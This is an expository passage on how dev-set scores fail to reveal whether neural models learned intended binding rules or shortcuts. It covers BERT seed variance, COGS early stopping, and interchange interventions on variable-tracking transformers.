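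Jordan found a different result with an unstable setup. He fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, a paraphrase-recognition task. After the correction for noise, the standard deviation was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) likewise reports that, in one fine-tuning project, the variation between seeds was roughly twice the usual sampling error. So a researcher has to measure the noise before attributing a gap between seeds to it.

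Even in a stable design, networks differed in their true accuracy on test images unlike the training images. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and estimated that the true standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.034 points on the ordinary validation set and 0.257 points on a set of sketches of the same kinds of object. Validation accuracy explained less than 1% of the variance in accuracy on the sketches, and no more than that on two other shifted sets.

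Jordan proves that the variance in true accuracy across runs equals the average covariance between a run's errors on two random items. Runs therefore differ more in true accuracy when errors on different items tend to occur together. A shortcut can cause this, because a run that relies on word overlap will tend to fail on many of the same swapped sentences. Every HANS swap item reveals that reliance, but very few dev items do.

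### Restricted range

Even without any noise, a narrow spread of dev scores makes them poor predictors. Consider a broad collection of models of many designs, whose dev accuracy has a standard deviation of one point and a correlation of r = 0.8 with accuracy on a held-out composition set. Among runs of a single design, the standard deviation might be only 0.1 points, a fraction u = 0.1 of the original spread. The correlation among those runs is then

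r′ = ru/√(1 − r² + r²u²),

which is 0.08/√0.3664, or about 0.13.

The formula follows from dividing the variance in held-out accuracy into two parts. In the broad collection, dev accuracy accounts for a share r² = 0.64, and everything else accounts for the other 0.36. Cutting the spread of dev accuracy to a tenth cuts the first part to a hundredth, 0.0064, and leaves the second unchanged. Dev accuracy then accounts for 0.0064 of a total of 0.3664, or 1.7% of the variance, and the correlation is the square root of that share, about 0.13. Halving the spread instead would lower the correlation only to about 0.55.

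A difference of a tenth of a point in dev accuracy goes with the same average change in held-out accuracy as before, but other causes affect held-out accuracy much more.

Something like the reverse happened in Yang and Park's city models. After ordinary fine-tuning, most runs had in-distribution accuracy near the top of the range. When Yang and Park repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty that discouraged the models from changing their internal representations of the cities, in-distribution accuracy ranged from 10% to 86%, and its correlation with the mixed score rose from 0.51 to 0.67. The penalty also changed what the models learned, so the formula can't explain the whole increase. But even in ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy after the first 4% of training ranked the runs in roughly the right order, before most of them had caught up in distribution. A measure taken before the scores converge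 may therefore be more informative than the final one.

### Unreliable scores

The figure of 0.13 assumes that the researcher knows each run's true dev accuracy. In practice there is only a score on a finite set, and its noise weakens the correlation further. The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that comes from real differences. With a true standard deviation of 0.1 points, an accuracy of 99.5% and 1,000 dev items, it is

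0.1²/(0.1² + 0.223²) ≈ 0.17.

Noise multiplies a correlation by the square root of the reliability. That square root is about 0.41 here, so a correlation of 0.13 falls to about 0.05. A researcher would need well over a thousand runs to tell a correlation that weak from zero.

This calculation uses the upper bound for the noise. If that bound overstated the noise variance by a factor of 2.5, as it did for Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks, the reliability would be about 0.33 and the correlation about 0.08, which is still nearly useless for choosing between two runs.

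With the upper bound again, a larger dev set has this effect:

| Dev items | Standard error in points | Reliability | Correlation with held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| 100,000 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| No limit | 0 | 1 | 0.13 |

Adding development items reduces the noise in each run's score, but it doesn't spread out the runs' true accuracies. These are so close together that adding items beyond about 10,000 helps little.

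The restricted-range formula assumes that held-out accuracy rises linearly with dev accuracy, with the same slope and scatter in the narrow band as in the broad collection. The reliability correction assumes that the noise is unrelated to either true score. Noise in the held-out score would weaken the observed correlation further.

These assumptions fit poorly when runs fall into two clusters. In the name-city task, a run that matches names would get nearly all the exchanged cities right, while one that uses the memorised table would get nearly all of them wrong, and no straight line with even scatter describes such scores. If both kinds of run were equally common at every dev score in the narrow band, the correlation there would be zero, not 0.13. If every matching run scored 99.9% and every table run 99.8%, true dev accuracy would separate them perfectly, however narrow the band. If the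 band contained only one kind of run, scores on the exchanged cities would vary so little that there would be almost nothing to predict.

The BERT runs are less of a problem in this respect. If every run had scored either 0% or 66% on the swaps, the two extremes, a mean of 19% would have implied a standard deviation of about 30 points. McCoy and colleagues found 17, so many of the runs must have scored in between.

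### The evidence in a single score

When runs fall into two clusters, a more useful question is how far one run's score should change the researcher's estimate of what that run has learned. If the researcher knows that a binding mechanism gets 0.1% of dev items wrong and a shortcut gets 0.2% wrong, then on 1,000 items they can expect one error on average from the mechanism and two from the shortcut.

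When errors are rare and independent, the probability of exactly k errors is close to λᵏe^(−λ)/k!, where λ is the expected number. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the observed score is under each explanation. Dividing the probability for the mechanism (λ = 1) by the probability for the shortcut (λ = 2) gives

e^(−1)/(2ᵏe^(−2)) = e/2ᵏ.

If the researcher started out thinking the two equally likely, the results would be:

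| Errors in 1,000 | Likelihood ratio for the mechanism | Probability of the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.72 | 73% |
| 1 | 1.36 | 58% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 25% |

A perfect score is therefore weak evidence for the mechanism, even though the shortcut makes twice as many errors. The name-city run that scored 99.9% made one error, which barely changes the estimate. Three errors are about three times as likely with the shortcut as with the mechanism. The estimate also depends on how often runs of this design learn the shortcut. If nine in ten do, a perfect score raises the probability of the mechanism only from 10% to 23%.

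Testing on more items makes the mechanism and the shortcut much easier to tell apart. On 10,000 items the ratio becomes e¹⁰/2ᵏ. Ten errors, the number expected from the mechanism, favour the mechanism by about 22 to one, and twenty errors favour the shortcut by about 48 to one. The correlations in the table were less encouraging because those runs' held-out scores depend mostly on things other than which procedure the run has learned, while in this example the error rate depends only on the procedure.

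None of this works if the two error rates are equal, because the likelihood ratio is then 1 for every possible score.

The researcher also has to know which procedure makes fewer errors. If the shortcut had the lower error rate, 0.1%, and the binding mechanism had the higher one, ten errors in 10,000 would favour the shortcut by 22 to one. Someone who assumed that the better score came from the better procedure would read the same result as strong evidence for binding, and a larger dev set would make them more confident in that mistake.

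### When the shortcut scores higher

Ravuru and Srivastava's results show that this reversal can happen with real data. Besides their standard BERT runs, they trained BERT together with a simple model whose only inputs are known shortcut features, such as word overlap and negation. This training gives less weight to examples that the simple model already predicts confidently, so learning the same shortcuts lowers BERT's training loss by less.

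| Training method | MNLI dev accuracy | Overlap pairs that don't follow |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.61% | 9.5% |
| Combined with a shortcut-only model | 83.72% | 54.3% |

A researcher who chose by dev score would keep the standard model, which is wrong on about nine in ten of the sentences where word overlap points to the wrong answer. The combined method hadn't produced a reliable binding mechanism either, since 54.3% is only slightly above guessing. It made BERT depend much less on overlap, but lowered the dev score by 0.89 points.

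The comparison covers two training methods with three runs each, so it doesn't show how often the order reverses between seeds of one method. But the gap in dev accuracy is unlikely to be due to chance, because it is several times the standard deviation between runs, which is 0.19 points for one method and 0.31 for the other. Some reliance on the shortcut raises accuracy on MNLI's own examples, and it would do the same on a larger dev set from the same source.

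## COGS: choosing a model when every candidate scores 100%

Ravuru and Srivastava's two training methods had different dev scores, so researchers could use the scores to choose one, even if it was the wrong one. But on COGS, which tests whether models can combine familiar words and phrases in new ways, most candidates score close to 100% on the dev set. Researchers still have to choose a design and decide when to stop training, and each choice has changed COGS accuracy on new combinations by tens of points.

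### From a sentence to who did what

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, gave models the task of translating simple English sentences into logical forms, which are formulas that spell out who did what to whom. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the correct output is:

`*cake(x4); hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2, x1) AND eat.theme(x2, x4)`

The numbers are word positions, counted from zero, so x1 is the hedgehog, x2 the eating and x4 the cake. The asterisk marks a noun that comes with "the". The last two parts contain the binding, with the hedgehog as the agent (the one who eats) and the cake as the theme (the thing eaten). If x1 and x4 were swapped there, the formula would mean that the cake ate the hedgehog.

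The word "hedgehog" occurs in a single training sentence, as the subject. The models then have to translate sentences in which it is the object, such as "Emma appreciated the hedgehog":

`*hedgehog(x3); appreciate.agent(x1, Emma) AND appreciate.theme(x1, x3)`

Training contains plenty of objects, so only the combination of this noun with this role is new.

Kim and Linzen generated 30,000 sentences from one grammar and used 24,000 for training, 3,000 as the dev set and 3,000 as an in-distribution test set. They then added 155 training examples, including the hedgehog sentence. Their held-out composition set, which they call the generalisation set, has 21 cases with 1,000 sentences each. Eighteen cases are lexical, meaning that they put a familiar word in a familiar structure where it did not appear in training. The other three are structural. In one, phrases such as "on the plate" modify only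 objects in training ("Noah ate the cake on the plate") but modify subjects in the test ("The cake on the table burned"). The remaining two nest clauses or phrases more deeply than any training sentence.

A model that handles "hedgehog" only as a subject could still score 100% on the dev set, because no sentence there has "hedgehog" as an object.

### Near-perfect scores, 2020 to 2021

Kim and Linzen trained a transformer and two LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes a sentence one word at a time. They trained each design five times with different random seeds.

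| Network | In-distribution accuracy | Generalisation accuracy | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96% | 35% | 6 points |
| LSTM, reading in one direction | 99% | 32% | 6 points |
| LSTM, reading in both directions | 99% | 16% | 8 points |

The transformer had the lowest in-distribution accuracy and the highest generalisation accuracy, although its lead over the first LSTM is too small to mean much. The two LSTMs had the same in-distribution accuracy, but one had twice the generalisation accuracy of the other.

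The transformer's 35% average combines very different results. It got 31% of sentences right when a noun that had appeared only as a subject in training was used as an object, but 87% when a noun that had appeared only as an object was used as a subject. It got 99% right when a verb that had appeared only in the active was used in the passive, and almost none right in the three structural cases.

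When Kim and Linzen gave each new word 100 training examples instead of one, the transformer's generalisation accuracy rose from 35% to 63%. On nouns seen as subjects in training and tested as objects, it rose from 31% to 86%. Dev accuracy fell from 96% to 94%, so choosing between the two training sets by dev score would have favoured the one that led to worse generalisation.

A low score on COGS doesn't always mean that a model bound the wrong noun to a role, because an answer must match the reference exactly to count as correct. One transformer's answer to "Emma appreciated the hedgehog" was a single asterisk, and its answer to "Paula packed" was correct except for a missing closing bracket. About 12% of the transformer's errors were malformed in this way, and each lowers the score as much as swapping the agent and theme would.

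In *Meta-Learning to Compositionally Generalize*, Conklin, Wang and colleagues (2021) reported that nearly all the models in their preliminary experiments scored above 99% on the COGS dev set, while their generalisation accuracy ranged from 10% to 70%. Much of that range comes from differences in design, but ten runs of one method that differed only in seed still scored between 54% and 73%.

That method trained a transformer so that each update, computed on one batch of sentences, also had to reduce the loss on a second batch of similar sentences. This was meant to discourage the model from memorising long stretches of a sentence. In the final comparison, an ordinary LSTM got 99.7% of the in-distribution test sentences right and an ordinary transformer got 99.5%, a difference of about six sentences in 3,000. The transformer had the higher generalisation accuracy, at 58.6% compared with 34.5%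 for the LSTM.

Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, changed something that most users of a transformer never look at. The vector for each word starts as the sum of two vectors, one for the word and one for its position, and designs differ in how large they make one relative to the other. Csordás and colleagues trained five runs with each of three scalings for 50,000 steps, and obtained these averages on COGS:

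| Scaling | Dev accuracy | Generalisation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors scaled up | 100% | 78% |
| No scaling | 100% | 62% |
| Position vectors scaled down | 100% | 80% |

The dev scores are rounded, so they could hide differences of up to about 15 sentences in 3,000. As with the BERT runs, differences of that size would be weak evidence about what a model has learned. The 18-point gap on the generalisation set is three times the largest standard deviation between seeds (6 points).

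A rule of thumb from another dataset wouldn't have settled the choice either. On PCFG, where models follow instructions for rearranging lists, models without scaling did better on longer inputs than models with enlarged word vectors, by 63% to 47%. On COGS, the models with enlarged word vectors did better than those without scaling. The third scaling did best on both datasets.

### Stopping too early

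Early stopping is a common way to decide how long to train a model. The researcher tests the model on the dev set at regular intervals, stops training when the score has not improved for a while, and keeps the checkpoint with the best score. This guards against overfitting, where a model keeps improving on its training examples but gets worse on new examples from the same source.

Kim and Linzen evaluated their transformer every 500 steps and stopped training after five evaluations without improvement. The models chosen this way averaged 35% generalisation accuracy. When Csordás and colleagues turned off early stopping in the original code and changed nothing else, accuracy rose to 65%. Their best model reached 81% after they also changed the scaling, fixed the learning rate and removed label smoothing, which discourages a model from becoming fully confident in its answers. Longer training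 alone therefore accounted for 30 of the 46 percentage points gained.

The 65% figure has no reported spread across seeds, and the original setup was very unstable. Changing its seed from 1 to 2, with early stopping on, reduced generalisation accuracy to 2.5%. But Csordás and colleagues found the same effect in their own code, over five runs per scaling. They marked where Kim and Linzen's rule would have stopped each run, and at that point some models had less than half their final generalisation accuracy.

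In this comparison, Kim and Linzen's transformers averaged 96% on the dev set, so dev accuracy could still improve, and a researcher who had insisted on 100% might have trained for longer. Once dev accuracy reaches 100%, it no longer gives a reason to keep training.

Suppose a model's dev accuracy reaches 100% at step 5,000 and stays there until step 50,000, while its accuracy on new combinations climbs from 35% to 80%. If the model is saved and evaluated every 500 steps, 91 checkpoints tie for the best dev score. The programmer's tie-breaking rule then determines whether the selected checkpoint gets 35% on new combinations, because it was the first to tie, or 80%, because it was the last.

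Dev scores usually fluctuate a little, which breaks the ties but doesn't improve the choice. Suppose the fluctuations on the plateau are pure noise, independent from one measurement to the next. If the best score so far came at the m-th measurement on the plateau, it is the highest of m equally good draws. The probability that it is still the highest after five more is

m/(m + 5),

which is 1/6 for the first measurement and 1/2 for the fifth. Working through the possible sequences, a rule that stops after five measurements without improvement keeps one of the first four models on the plateau about 55% of the time, and one of the first ten about 93% of the time. The exact choice is random, but it nearly always falls within 4,500 steps of the start of the plateau. If accuracy on new combinations is still rising then, the rule will usually choose a model that is far from its best.

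### Dev loss as a substitute

Dev loss can still separate models when accuracy no longer does, but choosing by it doesn't ensure that a model generalizes. Kim and Linzen stopped training when dev loss had failed to improve five times in a row, and got the 35% result. A model can reach its lowest dev loss and still be unable to translate sentences with a hedgehog as the object, because the dev set contains no such sentences.

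Unlike dev loss, loss on the generalisation set includes the new combinations. Csordás and colleagues tracked both losses through training in five runs on COGS. On the dev set, loss fell as accuracy rose. On the generalisation set, loss and accuracy rose together, so the models with the most correct answers also had the highest loss.

The same thing happened on CFQ, a dataset of questions that a model must turn into database queries, so they looked at individual items there to find out why. They separated the items the model got right at some point in training from those it never got right. Loss on the first group fell towards zero, but loss on the second grew, in some cases to very high values, and outweighed the improvement. They didn't repeat this breakdown on COGS, though the same explanation would fit.

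Some invented numbers show how this works:

| Stage | Items right | Loss on each | Items wrong | Loss on each | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 35% | 0.2 | 65% | 1 | 0.72 |
| Late | 80% | 0.01 | 20% | 8 | 1.61 |

Between the two stages, the model becomes more confident in all its answers, including the wrong ones. A loss of 8 means it gives the correct answer a probability of about 0.03%. Accuracy and average loss both more than double, so a researcher who kept the model with the lowest loss would keep the early, less accurate one. Csordás and colleagues therefore recommend choosing by accuracy, even with a validation set of new combinations.

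Dev loss might still be useful for choosing among the three scalings. The paper doesn't compare their final dev losses, so the best scaling may also have had the lowest dev loss. But using dev loss to decide when to stop training worked badly, and stopping at the lowest loss on the generalisation set would have worked badly too.

### A validation set of new combinations

COGS has a dev set for ordinary sentences but none for new combinations. Both teams working on it in 2021 concluded that researchers need one, separate from the final test.

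Conklin and colleagues took a small sample of the generalisation set and used it only to tune the settings of their training method. They then retrained the chosen models with new seeds before the final test, so that a lucky seed during tuning couldn't raise the final scores. Five ways of training a transformer ranked in the same order on the sample as on the final test, with scores from 54.7% to 64.1% on the sample and from 58.6% to 66.7% on the test. This agreement is not very surprising, because the sample came from the test set and had already guided the tuning.

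In-distribution accuracy also tended to rise along this ranking, but only from 99.5% to 99.7%. With LSTMs, it did not distinguish the five training methods, which all scored 99.7% while their generalisation accuracy ranged from 34.5% to 41.0%.

Each time a researcher compares two settings on such a validation set and keeps the better one, the choice becomes a little more tuned to the particular combinations in that set. Csordás and colleagues had only one generalisation set, so they compared their scalings on the same sentences they used for the final result, and the 81% is slightly inflated. But they compared only three scalings and the gaps were large, so luck can't account for much of that score.

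A separate final test corrects for lucky choices, but if it contains the same kinds of combination as the validation set, it can't show whether the chosen model handles other kinds. Csordás and colleagues suggest making the final test harder than the validation set, for instance with longer sentences, or using some datasets for development and others for testing. A more basic objection is that tuning on examples of new combinations is a form of preparation, when the test is meant to show how a model handles combinations that nobody prepared it for. According to Csordás and colleagues, CFQ's creators hold that researchers should tune only on in-distribution data, even though CFQ has a validation set of new combinations. On COGS, however, that means choosing among models that all score 100%.

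An average over many kinds of combination can also mislead. Because 18 of the 21 cases in COGS are lexical, a model that got all of those right and every structural case wrong would score 18/21, or about 86%. A model that scores 81% could therefore have failed every structural case. A researcher who tunes on the average could keep raising it without improving on structural cases such as "The cake on the table burned".

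### What a transformer can express

A transformer that scores zero on a structural case might have no way of representing the rule. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (Bruns, 2025) tests this with a handwritten solution in RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to a transformer's, so its programs can be converted into transformer weights. The program translates COGS sentences into the logical forms of ReCOGS_pos, a variant of COGS with simpler logical forms and a scoring method that ignores the order of their parts.

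The program compares each sentence with 19 fixed patterns, such as a noun followed by a verb and another noun. When it looks for a verb's agent or theme, it skips any noun that follows a preposition. It got all 3,000 in-distribution test sentences right. In the generalisation set, its only errors were on sentences with a phrase attached to the subject, where it scored 92.2%. Twenty transformers trained in the usual way averaged 19.7% on those sentences.

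This shows that a transformer can express a rule that covers nearly all the new combinations, so the low scores come from the solutions that training finds. It doesn't show that any ordinary training method would find the rule. The perfect scores on the lexical cases are less informative because Bruns built the word classes into the program, including the fact that "hedgehog" is a noun, which a trained model has to learn from one sentence. He had only preliminary results for COGS itself.

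Bruns also found a shortcut in the trained transformers. In a sentence such as "The girl beside the table ate the cake", they tend to mark the table as the agent because it is the noun nearest to the verb. He examined sentences with one verb and an agent to its left where the model got only the agent wrong. In 740 of these 765 errors, or about 97%, the model had chosen the nearest noun. Many other wrong answers contained several mistakes, and the analysis doesn't explain those.

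In both the training and dev sets, phrases like "beside the table" modify only objects, so the noun nearest to the left of an active verb is always its subject. A model that relies on this shortcut finds the right subject in every active dev sentence and can still score 100%.

Bruns also tested a prediction of this explanation. If the models go by the nearest noun, they should fail when the phrase is attached to the receiver of a gift, as in "Emma gave the girl beside the table a cake". Ten trained transformers averaged 13% on such sentences. Training on these sentences hardly helped when the phrase was attached to the subject, where accuracy reached only 22%. Adding one or two layers hardly helped either.

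### COGS and its successors in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use COGS. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) uses it as one of four standard benchmarks to compare ordinary fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that rewards a model for correct complete answers.

A successor called SLOG concentrates on structure, with 17 structural categories. Wei (2026), in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules*, compares five systems on it:

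| System | All categories | Phrase attached to the subject |
|---|---|---|
| AM-Parser, which uses hand-written rules of composition | 70.8% | 57.6% |
| Wei's system, which learns its rules from data | 67.3% | 0% |
| T5, a pre-trained transformer | 40.6% | 0.8% |
| LLaMA, a pre-trained transformer | 40.1% | 28.9% |
| Transformer trained from scratch | 27.1% | 0% |

All the figures except those for Wei's system come from the 2023 paper that introduced SLOG, so the table doesn't show how the far more capable language models of 2026 would do. Wei also used a slightly different scoring method, though he found that the two methods almost always agree. Scores still vary widely between seeds in places. On one type of question, AM-Parser averaged 41.4% across five runs, with a standard deviation of 42.4 points.

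Researchers still dispute whether the structural cases are a fair test, as they do with Ootani's untrained question. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) reviews the argument. Geiger and colleagues (2019) call a training set fair only if it shows every rule applied to every kind of phrase it can take. By that standard, all three structural cases in COGS are unfair. For example, training never shows a subject with a phrase attached. Jabbar and colleagues (2025) go further and call that case ill-posed. As part of their evidence, they note that pre-trained language models, whose training data included such subjects, handle it easily. But T5, which is also pre-trained, scored 0.8% on the same construction in SLOG, which suggests that pre-training isn't always enough.

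Moisio and colleagues consider the standard too strict. They argue that Jabbar and colleagues have shown only that these structural cases are harder than the lexical ones, and propose that they are harder because the training data contain so few kinds of structure. COGS has hundreds of different nouns but only a few ways of building a noun phrase, so a model can learn from many examples that nouns are interchangeable, but from very few that noun phrases are. When Moisio and colleagues added more ways of building noun phrases to the training data, transformers got better at attaching phrases to subjects. Across their datasets, diversity correlated with better generalisation to the same degree in lexical and structural cases. Varied spacing helped Kawata and colleagues' network in a similar way.

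## Variable programs: when accuracy is informative and what it misses at 99.9%

On COGS, a model can score 100% on the dev set by taking the nearest noun on the left as an active verb's subject. Wu and colleagues studied a task where the transformer's first shortcut works only about half the time, so overall accuracy shows when the model moves beyond it. Even there, a final score above 99.9% doesn't fully show how the model gets its answers.

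The task is to run 17-line programs. Each of the first 16 lines sets a letter equal to a digit or to a letter from an earlier line, and the last line asks for the value of one letter. To find it, the model has to follow a chain of one to four assignments back to a digit. The remaining lines are distractors, which lead to other digits or branch off from this chain. Wu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer with 37.8 million parameters from scratch, so it had never seen ordinary text or code.

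### Following the chain or taking the number on line 1

A shortened program looks like this:

```
a = 1
b = a
d = 2
e = d
c = b
f = e
#c:
```

The last line asks for c. Line 5 sets c to b, line 2 sets b to a, and line 1 sets a to 1, so the answer is 1. A model could also ignore the chain and return the number on line 1, which Wu and colleagues call the line-1 heuristic. It gives the right answer here, but not if the last line asks for f:

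| Question | Chain | Following the chain | Number on line 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `#c:` | c → b → a → 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `#f:` | f → e → d → 2 | 2 | 1 |

Line 1 always contains a digit because there is no earlier letter for it to refer to. It often contains the right digit because of how Wu and colleagues generated the programs. When a new line refers to an earlier letter, their generator picks which chain to extend with probability proportional to the cube of the chain's length. A chain of three assignments is 27 times as likely to grow as a chain of one. The generator chooses the letter in the question with the same weighting. Chains that begin on line 1 have more chances to grow, so the digit at the end of a long chain tends to be near the top of the program.

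The weighting toward long chains was meant to prevent a different shortcut. In early experiments with simpler generators, models solved the task without binding, for example by finding the longest chain and returning its number. The weighting made that rule unreliable by putting several long chains in each program, but it probably also made the number on line 1 a better guess.

### From 12% to 99.9%

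Accuracy on the test programs rose in three phases:

| Training steps | Test accuracy | Main procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | about 12% | Answer with some digit |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% after a sharp rise | Take the number on line 1, or on line 2 if there is one |
| Up to 105,400 | above 99.9% | Follow the chain where early lines give the wrong answer |

Wu and colleagues put the start of the third phase at step 14,000 in their figures but at step 34,000 in the text. Six runs with different random seeds all went through the three phases, at slightly different speeds, so the seed mattered much less here than it did for the BERT runs' scores on swapped sentences.

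Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, propose that transformers learn surface patterns first because an attention head that puts nearly all its weight on a surface token puts almost none on the right token, and the training signal for the right token shrinks as its attention weight falls.

The overall score separates the heuristic from the mechanism because the heuristic covers only part of the test set. In the name-city example, where coverage was 0.98, much better binding raised the dev score by only 1.6 points. On the variable programs, a model that relies on early lines reaches only about 56%, so learning to follow chains adds 44 points. Even with just 1,000 validation programs, the standard error at 56% is about 1.6 points, so this gap is far too large to be noise.

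All these programs come from the same generator as the training programs. A test set from that generator can still reveal a shortcut if the shortcut fails on enough of the programs.

### Accuracy by answer line and chain length

An overall accuracy of 56% doesn't show which procedure a model is using. A model that follows chains but gets each step right only 78% of the time would be right on 78% of one-step chains, 61% of two-step chains, 47% of three-step chains and 37% of four-step chains. Wu and colleagues balanced their programs across the four lengths, so this model would also average 56%.

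Breaking accuracy down by chain length shows whether a model follows chains or uses a shortcut. In the second phase, Wu and colleagues' model did better on longer chains. A model that followed chains step by step with occasional errors would do worse on longer ones. The result instead fits a model that takes numbers from the top of the program, because long chains tend to end there, while the digit for a one-step chain can be on any line.

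Accuracy by answer line also suggests the heuristic. The model was right more than 90% of the time when the correct digit was on line 1, and about 65% of the time when it was on line 2. A researcher with these breakdowns could identify the heuristic early in the second phase, long before accuracy rose to 99.9% and showed that the model had learned something else.

Breaking accuracy down by variable can also locate a failure inside a held-out composition set. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 59, where either number could be given directly or through a variable. During training, some variables never appeared in one of the two positions in the sum. Up to about step 14,500, accuracy on those untrained positions lagged behind accuracy on the other test sets because of a single variable, b, which the model could not handle at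 all in one untrained position. The model learned to handle it between steps 14,500 and 16,000, and accuracy on untrained positions ended at 99.6%. In a second run, k lagged instead, so checking only b would have missed the problem.

By the time Wu and colleagues finish training their model, its accuracy on the ordinary test set is near 100% for every chain length and every answer line, so breaking the results down this way no longer shows whether it follows the chain or uses a shortcut. If the model still takes the number on line 1 whenever that number is the right answer, it will score as well on those programs as if it had followed the chain.

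### How an interchange intervention works

Changing the input wouldn't settle this either. If line 1 of the short program becomes `a = 7`, the answer to `#c:` changes from 1 to 7 whether the model follows the chain or goes straight to line 1. Wu and colleagues therefore used interchange interventions to trace how the number moves through the network.

To apply the method to the short program, the researcher would copy it and change only line 1, to `a = 7`. They run the model on the copy and save its internal vectors at every token and layer. Then they run the model on the original program, but at one token and layer they replace the vector with the saved one and let the remaining layers finish. If the answer changes from 1 to 7, the replaced vector was carrying the number towards the answer. If it remains 1, the rest of the computation didn't take the number from there. The researcher repeats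 this for other tokens and layers, and over many programs, to find how often each replacement changes the answer to the new number.

If the model follows the chain, the number should pass from the "1" on line 1 to the "a" in `b = a`, then to the "b" in `c = b`, and then to the question. Replacing the vector at any of these tokens, at the right layer, should change the answer. If the model uses the heuristic, the number should go directly from line 1 to the final colon, where the model produces its answer, and replacing the vectors along the chain should not change the answer.

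### Two routes through the same model

Wu and colleagues found both routes in the finished model. When the answer came after line 2, the number generally moved along the chain, passing through the right-hand sides of the assignments in layers 6 to 9 and reaching the letter in the question by layer 10. When the answer was on line 1 and the chain had two or more steps, the number went to the final colon in the first layer. For one-step chains that ended on line 1, the model seemed to use a mixture of the two routes.

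They repeated the interventions on saved versions of the model from throughout training. When the answer was on line 1, replacing the vector at the final colon before layer 2 changed the model's answer more than 80% of the time in both the second and third phases. The model kept the line-1 heuristic and added a mechanism that overrides it when the chain leads elsewhere. The line-2 heuristic was active only early in training.

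Wu and colleagues also replaced the output of individual attention heads to see which ones moved the number. The heads mainly responsible differed from step to step, but one head in layer 8 was used in both the second and third steps of a chain. This suggests that the model represents a link similarly wherever it occurs in the chain, as expected of a general lookup.

They then replaced only part of a vector. They found ten directions that predicted the digit on a line and 26 that predicted the letter. Exchanging only the digit directions had the intended effect in 92% of cases, compared with 87% for the letter directions. So the model keeps names and values partly separate. Other researchers have used similar interventions to separate position from content.

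The evidence is weaker for the longest chains. In four-step programs, replacing a vector had no effect after the second assignment, although the model answered these programs correctly. Wu and colleagues also analysed only one of their six runs this way, so the other five may have reached 99.9% accuracy by a different combination of procedures.

Linear probes would have been misleading. Wu and colleagues trained probes on the vectors at the end of each line to read off the current value of every letter. The best probe recovered 31% of the values that had been set, and the complete list only 9% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model tracks only the links it needs. But the model reads from left to right, so it can't select those links while processing the assignments, before the question names a letter. More likely, it prepares all the chains and keeps each link at its own line,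 where a probe trained to read one complete list won't recover it.

### What a score of 99.9% leaves out

A model can get a near-perfect score by using a mixture of procedures. If half of the test programs had their answer on line 1, a model could use the heuristic on those, follow chains only on the rest, and still get almost everything right. The score wouldn't show how many programs the model solved with each procedure.

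Every training and test program has 16 assignments, so Wu and colleagues also tried programs of 2 to 25 lines. When the answer was on line 2 or later, accuracy stayed high across these lengths. When it was on line 1, accuracy dropped sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. The model gets these seemingly easiest programs wrong because it relies on a shortcut it learned for 16-line programs, and the chain-following mechanism doesn't compensate when that shortcut fails.

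Longer chains gave a similar result. The model was trained on chains of at most four steps, but it stayed accurate on chains of up to 13 as long as the answer was not on the first two lines. For answers near the top, accuracy fell as chains got longer. The model has one procedure that generalises very well to longer chains and another that doesn't, but averaging over answer lines would hide this difference and make the model appear to generalise moderately well.

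Wu and colleagues also tested held-out compositions. They trained another model without 10% of the possible pairs of letter and digit, such as `a = 1`, and added programs with those pairs to the test set. Accuracy rose along nearly the same curve and ended at about the same level as before. This is good evidence against a memorised table of letters and digits, but it is not evidence for or against the line-1 heuristic, which works equally well for any letter and digit. Finding that heuristic required either changing the program length or intervening inside the model.

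### Mechanisms that change after a shortcut

Wu and colleagues' model kept its shortcut and built on it. In *When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026), small transformers learned a shortcut, largely replaced it with the intended rule, and in some runs went back to the shortcut.

The input was five whole numbers between 0 and 19, and the task was to say whether their sum was odd or even. A possible shortcut is to check whether the largest number is odd or even. The task allows precise control over this shortcut, although it doesn't involve binding. The numbers 3, 8, 15, 6 and 1 sum to 33 and the largest is 15, so the shortcut gives the right answer. The numbers 3, 8, 14, 6 and 2 also sum to 33, but the largest is 14, so the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

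In the main experiment, the shortcut was right on 90% of the 16,384 training examples. Chou and Hoang tested each model on two other sets of 2,048 examples each. The shortcut was always right on the shortcut-consistent set and always wrong on the adversarial set. A model that uses only the shortcut would score 100% on the first set and 0% on the second, while a model that uses the sum would score 100% on both. They counted a run as having generalised if it got every adversarial example right in at least one of the checks they made every 100 epochs, or passes through the training data.

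With two layers and two attention heads per layer, 23 of 30 runs generalised. These runs used the shortcut at first, scoring nearly 100% on the shortcut-consistent set and close to zero on the adversarial set. Their adversarial accuracy then began to rise, after a few hundred epochs in some runs and more than 10,000 in others.

To find out when the network itself changed, Chou and Hoang looked for what they call robust heads. Removing the output of a robust head lowers accuracy on both sets, and its activity on examples from one set can stand in for its activity on the other. The first such head appeared at these times:

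| Layers and heads per layer | Runs with a robust head | Average epoch of the first one | Runs that generalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 head | 0 of 30 | never | 0 of 30 |
| 1 layer, 2 heads | 9 of 30 | 7,567 | 1 of 30 |
| 2 layers, 1 head | 27 of 30 | 3,226 | 16 of 30 |
| 2 layers, 2 heads | 30 of 30 | 960 | 23 of 30 |

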